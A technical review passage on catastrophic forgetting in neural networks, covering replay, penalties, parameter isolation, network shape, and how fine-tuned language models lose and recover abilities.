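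De Lange and colleagues give the same explanation for real networks, and their gradient measurements during replay support it. With replay, a network loses some old knowledge at the start of a new task and then relearns it. Penalties have the same weakness, since a quadratic penalty has no gradient until the weights have moved. In the two-weight model, EWC with λ = 1 follows the same path as replay, because its penalty equals the old loss. Experiments with EWC and distillation also showed the gap. GEM should do better in theory, because it blocks any step that opposes an old gradient, however small. In practice it had a larger gap than replay on Split MNIST, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

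The gap grows when consecutive tasks are less alike. In an experiment with three sets of rotated digits, increasing the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees reduced final average accuracy by only 6.6 points, but reduced the average low point from 94.3% to 69.2%.

The gap matters when a network is used while it is still learning, as in a working robot. A company can ignore it if it trains a copy of the network and releases that copy only when training is finished. De Lange and colleagues warn that someone who controls the incoming data could cause such collapses deliberately by changing its subject.

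### Measuring how quickly a network learns

A score at the end of a task does not show how quickly the network reached it. In *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026) therefore gave image classifiers up to ten training examples from a task before testing them on it. They did this for every task in a sequence, both those already learned and those still to come.

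Five examples were often enough to undo most of the forgetting on old tasks. Networks trained without protection against forgetting had fallen close to random guessing on some sequences, but after seeing these examples they came near the accuracy of networks that had used replay throughout. The same number of examples helped much less on tasks the networks had never seen, so the improvement came mainly from knowledge that had survived. Hetherington and Seidenberg's relearning test had shown the same thing in much smaller networks in 1989.

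The usual measure of plasticity, accuracy just after full training on a task, was nearly the same for all methods. But the short test on future tasks, which used only ten examples, showed that networks trained with EWC became steadily worse at picking up new tasks over sequences of 20. The usual measure missed this because full training gave the networks enough time to make up for slow learning.

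The researchers also proposed a score for the speed of adaptation, which they call per-shot plasticity. They measure the network's error after 0, 1, 2 and more examples, rescale the errors so that the worst becomes 1 and the best becomes 0, and take the average height of the resulting curve. A lower score means faster adaptation. Suppose one network's error goes from 0.80 to 0.30 to 0.20 with two examples, and another's goes from 0.80 to 0.70 to 0.20. Both end at 0.20, but the first scores 0.33 and the second 0.67, because the first made most of its improvement after a single example.

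The rescaling has a serious drawback. A network whose error goes from 0.80 to 0.75 to 0.74 also scores 0.33, although it has hardly learned anything. Per-shot plasticity describes the shape of the improvement and not its size, so it is only useful alongside the errors. Inamdar and colleagues infer that replay reduces a network's ability to adapt rapidly, because replay methods had worse per-shot scores than plain training. The drawback affects this conclusion, since those methods also did very well in absolute terms after a few examples. The Vietnamese test that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used on language models avoids this problem, because it measures the area under the error curve without rescaling it. But a network that starts with a lower error then gets a better score even if it learns no faster.

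### Benchmarks for language models

These measures suit a network that starts with no skills and learns them one task at a time. A pretrained language model already has many skills, most of which never appear as a task in the sequence. Backward transfer cannot measure the loss of these skills because the matrix has no column for them.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TRACE*, added a comparison with the starting model for this reason. Their benchmark trains a chat model on eight tasks in order, with 5,000 examples each. The tasks include school science questions, summaries of city council meetings, the stance of Chinese social media posts, simplified German news, arithmetic and the completion of Python code. The researchers report average accuracy and backward transfer on these tasks, but they also test the model on M general benchmarks that it does not train on:

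ΔG = (1/M) Σₘ [G(t, m) − G(0, m)]

G(0, m) is the original model's score on general benchmark m, and G(t, m) is its score after t tasks. Two similar measures track changes in how well the model follows instructions and how safely it responds.

The extra tests showed a much larger loss in mathematics than the backward transfer score suggested. After ordinary fine-tuning on the TRACE tasks, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat had a backward transfer of −7.0%, which looks fairly mild, but its accuracy on a benchmark of school mathematics problems fell from 28.8% to 2%. The models' multilingual abilities, however, generally improved. These models date from 2023 and stronger ones may behave differently, but the reason for testing general abilities separately still holds.

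TRACE divides the sum in backward transfer by the number of tasks, T, instead of T − 1, so its values are an eighth smaller than the standard formula would give for eight tasks. Subtracting backward transfer from average accuracy therefore gives exactly the average score on each task just after training on it. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, ordinary fine-tuning had an average accuracy of 48.7 and a backward transfer of −8.3, which implies an average of 57.0 on newly learned tasks. With replay, the figures were 55.5 and +2.6, which implies 52.9. In all five models in the study, replay gave a better final result but slightly lower scores on newly learned tasks, a small stability-plasticity trade-off that neither average accuracy nor backward transfer shows directly.

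TRACE is also closer to the task-incremental setting than to the class-incremental setting, because each task has its own prompt, which specifies the kind of answer required. *SAE-FD* (2026), which still uses TRACE to test a new method, describes the benchmark's scoring rules. Classification and arithmetic answers must match the reference exactly, science answers are scored only on their first letter, and code completions get partial credit for similar text. A model that gives the right class but adds an explanation would therefore fail an exact-match test. The resulting drop in accuracy would look like forgetting even if the model had changed only the form of its answers.

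In continual pretraining, new text does not arrive as a list of separate tasks. *TiC-LM* (2025) is a web-scale benchmark for pretraining language models as the data changes over time. A lower score on old material can then mean that the model has lost something useful, such as how to solve an equation, or that it has correctly stopped naming a former office-holder as the current one. Backward transfer counts both as forgetting unless the benchmark separates knowledge that should last from facts that should change.

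## Separate parameters for old and new tasks in smaller networks

Parameter isolation gives old and new tasks different weights. Dynamically expandable representations, the method whose features kept improving in Kim and Han's comparison, is one form of it. In the two-weight model, for example, the weights are (1, 0) after the old task. If a researcher freezes w1 and trains only w2 on the new task, w2 falls to −1, and the model solves both tasks without stored data or a penalty.

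Freezing w1 preserves the old answer only because x2 is 0 in the old task, which keeps w2 out of the calculation. If x2 were 1 in both tasks, the new value of w2 would change the old answer from 1 to 0 even though w1 stayed the same. A design therefore has to freeze the old weights and also keep the new ones from affecting old answers.

### Progressive networks

The most direct design gives every task its own network. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, call each of these networks a column. They train the first column on the first task and freeze it. For the next task they add a column with random weights, which also receives the features of the frozen column through lateral connections. Layer i of column k computes

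h_i^(k) = f(W h_{i−1}^(k) + Σ_{j<k} U_j h_{i−1}^(j))

where W holds the column's own weights, U_j holds the lateral connections from column j, and f sets negative values to zero. Training changes only W and the U_j of the newest column. The connections run from older columns to newer ones and never back, so a new column cannot affect an old answer. At test time, the user has to name the task, and the network answers from the matching column.

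Rusu and colleagues tested whether features learned on earlier video games help with new ones. They measured the area under each network's learning curve as a percentage of the area for a single network trained only on the new game. Across twelve Atari games, progressive networks with four columns averaged 141%, while fine-tuning a network pretrained on one game averaged 133%. Progressive networks with two columns averaged 132%, so the advantage over fine-tuning was small and required several earlier games. A control network with a frozen column of random weights reached only 96%, so the benefit came from learned features rather than extra size.

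Isolating the old columns guarantees that the network keeps what it learned on earlier tasks, but on two of the twelve games those columns made learning worse. In the worst cases, the network relied entirely on old visual features and developed no new ones, although the new column had room for them. Rusu and colleagues suggest that the old features may lead quickly to a mediocre solution.

### Reserving weights inside one network

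Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, avoid adding columns by making room inside a network of fixed size. Their method repeats four steps for each task:

1. Train the free weights on the task. The frozen weights of earlier tasks take part in the calculation but do not change.
2. Set the smallest of the newly trained weights in each layer to zero, usually 50% or 75% of them.
3. Retrain the remaining new weights briefly to recover the lost accuracy, then freeze them.
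4. Release the zeroed weights for the next task.

A mask records which task first used each weight. When the user specifies a task, the network switches off every weight first used by a later task, which restores the network exactly as it was after training on the specified task.

Mallya and Lazebnik started with a network trained on ImageNet, then trained it to classify birds, cars and flowers as well. The combined network took up 595 megabytes, compared with 2,173 for four separate networks. With 50% pruning after ImageNet and 75% after each later task, the average error on cars was 18.1%, compared with 14.0% for a separate network and 56.4% when only a new head was trained.

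The old task loses accuracy before any new task is learned, when pruning removes some of its weights. Removing half of them raised the ImageNet error from 28.4% to 29.3%. Removing three quarters raised it to 30.9%, but reduced the error on cars, a later task, from 18.1% to 15.8%. The pruning ratio therefore sets the balance between old and new tasks, much as λ does in a penalty. Later tasks also have fewer free weights. The error on cars was 16.0% when they were the first of three added tasks, 18.3% when they were second and 19.9% when they were third.

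### Adding features and sharing a head

Progressive networks and PackNet both require the task's identity. Yan, Xie and He (2021) designed dynamically expandable representations (*DER*) for the class-incremental setting, where the system does not receive this information.

At each stage they freeze the existing backbones and add another, which starts as a copy of the latest one. They train it on the new classes and a small store of old examples. They also train a temporary extra head to distinguish the new classes from each other and from a single category containing all the old classes, which pushes the new backbone to learn features that the others lack. They then prune the new backbone, reset the main head and retrain it on the same number of examples from each class. At test time, every backbone processes the image, and the main head classifies it using their concatenated features.

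In an experiment with ten stages on CIFAR-100, adding backbones raised final accuracy from 40.8% to 63.1%, and the extra head raised it to 65.3%. The backbones keep what they learned, but the head can still forget because it changes at every stage. It relies on replay, with 2,000 stored images in this experiment.

### What growth costs

Yan and colleagues used ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers and 11.2 million weights, which makes a convenient unit. One copy per task gives 56 million weights after five tasks and 560 million after fifty. Lateral connections add more. If column k receives from each earlier column a set of lateral weights as large as its own, it has k times 11.2 million weights, and K columns together have

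11.2 million × K(K + 1)/2

This comes to 168 million parameters for five tasks and 14.3 billion for fifty. Rusu and colleagues compress the old features before passing them on, which would lower these totals, but they still describe the growth as quadratic. They found that each added column used less of its capacity, so pruning could remove much of the excess.

PackNet keeps its 11.2 million weights and adds only a mask, which takes at most 3 bits per weight for five tasks and 6 bits for fifty. Its limit is that each new task has fewer free weights to train. If the first task keeps half the weights and every later task keeps a quarter of those still free, the fifth task can train about 2.4 million weights, but the fiftieth can train only about six weights. Dividing the weights equally would give each of the fifty tasks 224,000.

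| Design, starting from ResNet-18 | Weights after 5 tasks | Weights after 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive columns, full lateral connections | 168 million | 14.3 billion |
| Expandable representations, no pruning | 56 million | 560 million |
| Expandable representations, pruned | about 5 million | about 20 million |
| PackNet | 11.2 million plus mask | 11.2 million plus mask |

The pruned figures in the table are estimates, calculated as if every stage added the same number of weights. Yan and colleagues report averages over all stages, which were 2.9 million weights for five stages and 10.2 million for fifty. Pruning reduced accuracy only slightly. Over fifty stages, average accuracy was 72.1% with pruning and 72.4% without, while the best competing method reached 64.3% and joint training 81.7%. The runs all divided the same 100 classes, so each stage in the fifty-stage run had only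 two classes to learn. Pruning would probably remove fewer weights if the fifty tasks were large and unrelated.

The method requires extra computation as well as storage. *Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition* (2024) criticises it because every prediction has to run through all the backbones, including those that contribute nothing to the answer.

### The routing problem

Without a task label, a system with separate parts for each task must determine which part to use. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) lists this as an open problem for systems that add one network per task. Suppose each network classifies 95% of its own task's images correctly, and a router picks the correct network 80% of the time. If the tasks have different classes, choosing the wrong network gives a wrong answer, so overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.80 = 76%, even though no network has forgotten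 anything.

The router is trained on the same stream as the other parameters, so without stored data it never gets examples from two tasks together. This is the class-incremental problem with tasks in place of classes. Running all the networks and taking the most confident answer is unreliable, because none of them has learned how to respond to another task's images. Yan and colleagues avoid a separate router by using one head to compare all the classes, but that head needs replay for the same reason a router does.

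Isolation also stops later learning from improving older skills. If a progressive network first learns to recognise cars and later develops a better wheel detector, the car column cannot use that detector because no connections run from newer columns to older ones. PackNet's mask likewise switches off later weights when the network performs an older task. Both designs lose the benefit of overlap in McClelland and colleagues' network, where learning facts about one bird improved its answers about others.

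This limit depends on which parts of the network can use the new features. In dynamically expandable representations, the old backbones stay frozen, but the shared head can use new features to recognise old classes. Yan and colleagues measured backward transfer of +1.36%, while five competing methods had values from −3.2% to −16.3%. They used a head trained on all the data so far and restricted its choices to classes from the same stage. The gain therefore shows that the new features contain useful information about old classes, but it does not show that the deployed system classifies them more accurately.

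### Width and depth

A network's shape can also affect forgetting, even when tasks are not isolated and all the weights remain trainable. Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, trained image classifiers on sequences of tasks without any protection against forgetting. Making a ten-layer residual network eight times as wide reduced average forgetting on CIFAR-100 from 37.3 to 29.4 points. It also raised accuracy on newly learned tasks from 81.1% to 87.5%, so the network became more stable without losing plasticity. In wider networks, the gradients of different tasks were closer to perpendicular, which brings the dot product in the first-order rule closer to zero. Extra depth did not reduce forgetting and sometimes increased it.

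*Architecture Matters in Continual Learning*, a follow-up by Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2022), compared whole network designs. On 20 tasks from CIFAR-100, forgetting averaged 36.8 points in ResNet-18 and 8.7 in a simple three-layer convolutional network with a fifth as many weights. Their accuracy on new tasks was similar, at 74.9% and 76.4%. Much of the difference in forgetting came from one step in ResNet-18 that averages each feature over the whole image, leaving the head with few inputs. Removing this step cut forgetting to 11.2 points and hardly changed accuracy on new tasks.

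Widening a network normally makes it larger, so these results do not settle what happens at a fixed size. In *Rethinking the Stability-Plasticity Trade-off in Continual Learning from an Architectural Perspective*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) varied the network's shape while keeping the number of weights within 3%. They used ten tasks of ten ImageNet classes each and a method with replay. A wider, ten-layer network was less accurate than ResNet-18 on new tasks (83.4% against 86.4%) but forgot less (33.2 points against 35.8). A narrower, 26-layer network differed from ResNet-18 by less than 0.3 points on both measures, well within the variation between runs. The experiment supports a trade-off when a network becomes shallower and wider, but provides little evidence about networks deeper than ResNet-18.

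This trade-off is not universal either. In the 2022 experiments, two networks, each with about 0.7 million weights, learned to classify rotated digits. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 29.6 points in the network with two wide layers and by 32.1 points in the one with eight narrower layers, but both reached about 96% on new tasks.

### Dual-Arch

Lu and colleagues' remedy, Dual-Arch, uses one network of each shape. The plastic network has ResNet-18's depth but is narrower, and the stable network has its width but half as many blocks of layers. For each task, they first train the plastic network on the current data and any replayed examples, with no other protection against forgetting. Then they freeze it and use it to teach the stable network, which minimises

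L = ½ L_labels + ½ L_teacher + L_retention

L_labels is the error against the correct labels, and L_retention is the term an existing continual learning method adds to protect old knowledge. L_teacher measures how far the stable network's probabilities are from the plastic network's. The plastic network's probabilities carry more information than a label. For a picture of a leopard, it may give "tiger" a much higher probability than "bus". Only the stable network makes predictions at test time.

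Lu and colleagues added Dual-Arch to five existing methods. The table shows the results for CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. The weight counts are in millions and include every network held during training.

| Method | Weights, ResNet-18 | Weights, Dual-Arch | Final accuracy, ResNet-18 | Final accuracy, Dual-Arch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 22.4 | 15.1 | 54.9% | 57.7% |
| WA | 22.4 | 15.1 | 57.0% | 59.8% |
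| Expandable representations | 112.2 | 55.9 | 61.8% | 66.2% |
| Foster | 22.5 | 15.4 | 58.7% | 61.2% |
| MEMO | 87.2 | 53.1 | 58.5% | 65.4% |

Dual-Arch raised final accuracy in all 20 comparisons across four benchmarks, by 0.4 to 10.3 points, with about a third to a half fewer weights. It also beat ArchCraft, a single network shape designed for continual learning, in 17 of the 20. The paper's headline 87% reduction in weights comes from another experiment, in which a smaller Dual-Arch with expandable representations averaged 0.9 points higher accuracy than the full ResNet-18 version. Training took 1.4 to 1.8 times as long, because the two networks have to train one after the other.

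Forgetting fell in 19 of the 20 comparisons. The exception was WA on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, where forgetting rose from 19.1 to 24.9 points although final accuracy improved by 8.2 points.

Removing the teacher from Dual-Arch lowered average accuracy by 2.6 points, but replacing it with a second network of the stable shape lowered it by only 0.7. About three quarters of the teacher's benefit therefore comes from having a separate network learn each task first, rather than from the teacher's special shape. Dual-Arch does not isolate old knowledge, since the stable network still overwrites its own weights and depends on the added method to limit forgetting.

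### From image classifiers to larger models

These experiments show that two networks of the same size can forget by different amounts, so a comparison of continual learning methods should keep the architecture fixed. The choice of which layers to train matters too. In *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026) found that training more of a ResNet-18's layers was associated with larger updates and more forgetting, and changed which methods did best.

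The evidence is a much weaker guide to network size. *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning* (2024) found that widening simple feed-forward networks helps less as they get wider, but its analysis does not cover the attention layers of transformers. Results conflict on depth. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why deeper networks forget more, but in *Grow-Prune-Freeze Networks* (2026), deeper networks did better in nearly every experiment, possibly because there was little training data.

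Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, explain why width helps in some experiments and not in others. With the usual network setup, a wider network's features change less during training. When they rescaled the outputs and learning rate so that features changed equally at every width, wider networks no longer forgot less than narrower ones. Earlier work had found that longer training removes the benefit of width, and they attribute this to longer training letting the features change more. Width therefore protects old knowledge by limiting how much the features change, so a large model whose features keep changing would not have that protection.

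Most of these networks started from random weights and learned to sort images into classes, often with clear boundaries between tasks and sometimes with task labels. Fine-tuning a language model starts from pretrained weights, and a single request may draw on several skills at once, so it is harder to assign each skill its own weights. Adapters, expert layers and memory layers apply related ideas to language models. In a result relevant to pretraining, Graldi and colleagues found that when the first task contained many varied classes, later tasks needed little change in the features, and wider networks again forgot less. This gives reason to expect large pretrained models to forget less than small ones, but experiments on small images cannot show how much less.

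## What large language models forget when they are trained further

Pretraining resembles joint training, since a batch of web text may contain a recipe, a court ruling and a Python program. Later training is usually brief by comparison. In one experiment from *Forgetting in Language Models*, a model with 205 million parameters trained on 30 billion tokens of general text and then on a set of 10 million tokens of mathematics, 1/3,000 the size of the general text.

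Nobody has a full list of the abilities that pretraining produces, so researchers measure forgetting with substitutes, such as the loss on general text or the average score on a few exams. These measures can give different estimates of how much a model has forgotten. Many developers who fine-tune a model also lack access to its pretraining data, so they cannot test the model on that data or replay it.

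### Do larger models forget less?

Two well-known studies seem to contradict each other on what models forget when they are trained further. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, worked mostly with image classifiers pretrained on about 14 million pictures. They fine-tuned each classifier on five classes of small photographs and then on five others. They varied the learning rate and the number of steps on the second task to plot a trade-off curve for each model, and the curves improved steadily with model size. A vision transformer with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first task, while one with 86.7 million lost less than 0.5%. Over a sequence of ten tasks, the larger model lost 1.8% on average.

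Larger networks forgot less only if they had been pretrained. Residual networks trained from scratch forgot about equally at every size. They also forgot more than pretrained networks whose training Ramasesh and colleagues had stopped early to give both groups the same starting accuracy on the first task. A possible reason is that pretrained networks represent different classes with less similar features. The average overlap between classes, where 0 means their features are perpendicular, was 0.91 in a 101-layer network trained from scratch and 0.47 in its pretrained counterpart. Larger pretrained networks had even less overlap. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) describes another explanation from earlier work, that the loss has less curvature around pretrained weights.

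Ramasesh and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on language models with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on film reviews and then on Wikipedia. The best combined accuracy on the two kinds of text again rose with size, though without the regular mathematical pattern of the image experiments.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, reported the opposite trend. They fine-tuned BLOOMZ, a family of multilingual models, on five writing tasks in turn, from simplifying text to writing headlines. After each task, they tested the models on general benchmarks and calculated the percentage drop in each score from its starting value. The forgetting columns below show the average of those drops over the five stages.

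| BLOOMZ parameters | Knowledge, start | Knowledge, end | Forgetting | Reading, start | Reading, end | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2% | 23.8% | 9.5% | 36.8% | 27.3% | 18.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7% | 24.5% | 10.7% | 42.7% | 30.1% | 24.3% |
| 3 billion | 30.0% | 24.3% | 14.6% | 48.3% | 31.4% | 27.6% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1% | 25.6% | 18.4% | 48.8% | 33.1% | 26.8% |

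The knowledge questions have four options, so a model that guesses gets 25% right. All four models finished within about a point of that. The smallest had started only 2 points above chance and the largest 8, and both lost nearly all of that margin. The rising forgetting score therefore mainly reflects how far above chance each model started, and Luo and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

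The reading tests leave more room for comparison. They also have four options, so guessing would score about 25 points on average. After subtracting those 25 points from every score, the smallest model kept 2.3 of its 11.8 points (19%) and the largest kept 8.1 of its 23.8 (34%), so the largest model forgot less by this measure.

Luo and colleagues' result for mT0, a related family of models, is harder to explain away. The version with 3.7 billion parameters started ahead of the 1.2-billion version on reasoning, at 48.6% against 45.4%, but finished behind it, at 38.4% against 40.2%. The larger model therefore lost more and finished with a lower score. However, Luo and colleagues used the same learning rate for every size and only one order of tasks, which gives a single point for each model instead of a trade-off curve. The larger mT0 might have done better with a lower learning rate.

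The two studies also tested different kinds of old knowledge. Ramasesh and colleagues usually tested the first task in the fine-tuning sequence, while Luo and colleagues tested abilities from pretraining. Ramasesh and colleagues also tested pretraining knowledge in an appendix, and those results are much less reassuring. After fine-tuning on photographs of house numbers, the largest vision transformer fell from 47.7% to 30.2% on its pretraining task, and the smallest from 27.2% to 0.9%. The largest residual network fell from 44.6% to 0.3%. It lost more points than the smallest residual network only because it started higher, as both ended near zero.

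So the studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Narrow fine-tuning can wipe out abilities from pretraining at any model size tested, but larger pretrained models usually have more of them left afterwards.

### Counting the questions lost and gained

A model can forget some facts and learn others while its average score stays the same. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared models question by question because, as they put it, remembering one American president does not make up for forgetting another. They counted a question as forgetting if a model answered it correctly before further training and wrongly afterwards, and as backward transfer if the reverse happened.

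On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are luck. If a question has k options and a model guesses whenever it doesn't know, there is one lucky answer for every k − 1 wrong ones. With an accuracy of a, the share of lucky answers is

x = (1 − a)/(k − 1)

Harmon and colleagues estimate the forgetting due to chance by multiplying the lucky answers before training by the error rate afterwards:

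F_chance = [(1 − a_before)/(k − 1)] · (1 − a_after)

Suppose a model's accuracy on 100 four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, with 18 questions lost and 8 gained. The average shows a loss of 10. There were about 6.7 lucky answers before training, and 30% of 6.7 is 2, so the adjusted figures are 16 lost and 6 gained. (For the same accuracies and 10 points of raw forgetting, the paper gives an adjusted figure of about 6, but its formula gives 8.)

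The correction is probably too small, because it treats a question that the model guessed before training as no harder than any other afterwards. If training changed nothing and the model scoring 80% guessed again on the 27% of questions it doesn't know, it would lose 5 points and gain 5 by luck, of which the formula would remove only 1.3. Real models seem to repeat many of their guesses, since INTELLECT-2, which training had barely changed, lost only 1.3 points and gained 1.4. Even so, differences of a point or two between models mean little.

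The researchers applied this method to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks. The table shows a selection of the results. Figures are percentages of the questions, corrected for chance, and the third column gives an estimate of how many answers the model really knew before the further training.

| Further training | Resulting model | Known before | Lost | Gained |
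|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 Instruct, 3 billion | 50.2 | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 Instruct, 32 billion | 72.3 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Continual pretraining on code | Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 50.9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| Continual pretraining on code | Qwen2.5 Coder, 32 billion | 74.6 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Continual pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5 Math, 7 billion | 60.4 | 12.9 | 6.3 |
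| Reasoning, from a base model | R1 Distill Qwen, 32 billion | 72.3 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Reasoning, small dataset | s1.1, 7 billion | 62.1 | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning, small dataset | s1.1, 32 billion | 74.3 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning, large mixed dataset | OpenThinker2, 32 billion | 74.3 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| Mathematics, large dataset | OpenMath2, 8 billion | 54.5 | 28.8 | 4.2 |
| Code reasoning, large dataset | Nemotron Code Reasoning, 14 billion | 72.1 | 14.9 | 5.8 |

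Most of these losses are modest, which challenges the view that each further stage of training erodes earlier learning. The large losses come mainly from training on narrow data. OpenMath2 lost more than half of its starting model's knowledge, while the OpenThinker models, trained on a broader mixture, lost much less. But these are finished models from different developers, and they differ in many ways besides the breadth of their data. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the results of heavily training models already tuned to follow instructions.

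Larger models generally forgot less, and the pattern is clearer when forgetting is measured as a share of what each model had known. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to requests, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 17% of its correct answers and the 32-billion model lost 9%. For continual pretraining on code, the share lost fell from 13% to 9%, although the number of points lost first rose with size and then fell.

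The averages also combine subjects with very different results. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, instruction tuning gained 15.9 points and lost 4.5 in mathematics, but gained 3.0 and lost 15.2 in the category the researchers call culture. That category contains only two tests, on sports and film recommendations, so it is weak evidence about cultural knowledge in general.

Some of the apparent forgetting was a change in how the models answered. Code-trained models sometimes put their answer inside a Python program, or gave the number from a multiple-choice option when the test required its letter. A coding model asked who had been president of the United States might answer and then write code. Apparent losses after continual pretraining on code shrank considerably when the researchers showed the models a few worked examples first.

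### How much room the model has left

The models in that comparison came from many training pipelines. *Forgetting in Language Models* reports more controlled experiments, mostly with models of up to 46 million parameters. Its central claim is that a model can learn without forgetting if it has spare capacity and some signal that preserves its old behaviour.

Estimates of how much a transformer can store range from about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters would hold 1.5 to 3 megabytes. The researchers pretrained one such model on 20 tokens per parameter and another on 17,000, then fine-tuned both on Spanish while penalising changes to their old predictions. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained one could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. Joint training did not help, since a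 small model trained to convergence on a mixture of English and Spanish did not reach a low loss on both. Replay cannot remove this conflict, which also arose when the two-weight model had to solve a third task.

That comparison is somewhat unfair because the lightly trained model also had less English to lose. To address this, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they pretrained models of different sizes to the same loss, and the larger ones still forgot less. Spare capacity may therefore partly explain why long pretraining makes small models harder to fine-tune, alongside the greater fragility that other studies have measured.

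To preserve old behaviour, they penalised the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

Here p(x) is the original model's probability for a possible next token and q(x) is the new model's. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the new model gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.08. It is zero only when the predictions match exactly. Ordinary replay trains the model to predict the token that actually came next, whereas this penalty keeps the probabilities of all possible next tokens close to the original model's.

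The model itself can generate the text used to compare the predictions. The researchers gave a Llama model with a billion parameters only the marker that begins every text. Although its developers had already tuned it for conversation, it produced text like that found in pretraining data, including the start of a clinical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. They then fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. Adding a KL penalty on the self-generated texts prevented almost all of this decline.

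A substitute corpus from the open model OLMo 3 worked equally well with the KL penalty. But when the researchers used the same corpus for ordinary replay, Llama forgot more than it did with no replay. They suggest this happened because Llama had to learn the new corpus as well as Verilog. Data that resembles a model's original training data is therefore a poor substitute for it unless the training also preserves the model's old predictions.

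The learning rate creates another trade-off. Lower rates reduced forgetting, but only up to a point. Beyond that, a rate ten times lower required ten times as many steps and brought no further benefit. With replay, small models could train at a high rate and reach the same Spanish loss much faster, without the forgetting that high rates otherwise cause. The researchers conclude that learning and forgetting are not inherently opposed. Their evidence supports this for models with spare capacity that learn a single new task. They did not test long sequences of tasks, which might reveal a loss of plasticity.

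### Erased or hard to reach?

Training can destroy information completely, as the two-weight model shows. Training on the new task lowers both weights by the same amount, so only the difference between them is preserved. Weights that start at (1, 0) and weights that start at (2, 1) both end at (½, −½). The old answer was 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, but nobody could work out which from the final weights.

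Language models often seem to forget abilities they still have. A model has to infer from a prompt what sort of response to give. Fine-tuning on one sort of response can bias that inference, so that a question about history gets an answer suited to a coding exercise. According to Harmon and colleagues' summary, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) argued that fine-tuning skews this inference rather than erasing the underlying abilities. Zheng and colleagues (2025) call a drop in performance "spurious forgetting" when the knowledge is still there. *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups both papers with others suggesting that some declines come from how a model accesses and applies what it knows. Another study in Harmon and colleagues' review attributes the losses on the TRACE benchmark mainly to weaker instruction following.

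The strongest evidence that a model still has knowledge it seems to have forgotten is recovering that knowledge without changing the model's weights. If the model answers correctly after seeing a few examples of the answer format, none of which contain the answer, it must have had the knowledge all along. Harmon and colleagues found this in some of the code-trained models they tested. Failing to recover an answer is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because a better prompt might have worked.

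Recovery by retraining, as with the new heads in Kim and colleagues' classification tests, is harder to interpret because the model can also learn the task afresh during retraining. A good control would be to give the same retraining to a model that had never learned the task. Any advantage for the original model would then come from what it had kept. That advantage would not prove that the whole skill was intact, because fragments of old knowledge can speed up relearning.

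### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

Two methods from 2026 restore lost abilities without repeating the fine-tuning. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, start from the difference between a fine-tuned weight matrix and the original:

Δ = W_tuned − W_base

Singular value decomposition splits this matrix of weight changes into separate patterns, each with a strength. Random disturbances produce many weak patterns of similar strength, while a consistent signal in the training data should produce a few strong ones. The DG-Hard method removes the weak patterns and adds the rest back to the original weights. For a square matrix, the cut-off is about 2.86 times the median strength, so if the median is 0.01, the method keeps only patterns stronger than about 0.0286. It needs no data or further training.

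Abro and Tahir fine-tuned two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on seven tasks each and tested them on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least 3 points and 55 rose by at least that much. On average, a method called DG-Hard recovered 81% of the losses, kept 73% of the gains and retained 97% of the accuracy on the new tasks. A simpler method, which takes a weighted average of the weights from before and after fine-tuning, recovered 76% of the losses but kept only 56% of the gains. DG-Hard also restored safety behaviour that fine-tuning on harmless data had weakened.

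Much of the damage in these models was therefore unnecessary for the new task. But the result does not show that the fine-tuned weights still held the lost abilities, because removing a pattern from Δ puts the original values back in that part of the matrix. This could restore even knowledge that training had completely erased.

Such repairs may fail when the weights have changed more. Harmon and colleagues averaged the weights of each of several heavily trained models with those of its starting model, and found no reliable benefit. One of the averaged models repeated words and phrases, often without reaching an answer. The researchers suspect that averaging worked better in earlier studies because the weights had changed less.

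HyperRepair leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and adds a small network with about 0.13% as many parameters as the main model. This network takes the main model's internal activity as input and corrects it just before the final layer. A gate that depends on the prompt strengthens the correction for general questions and weakens it for questions in the model's speciality.

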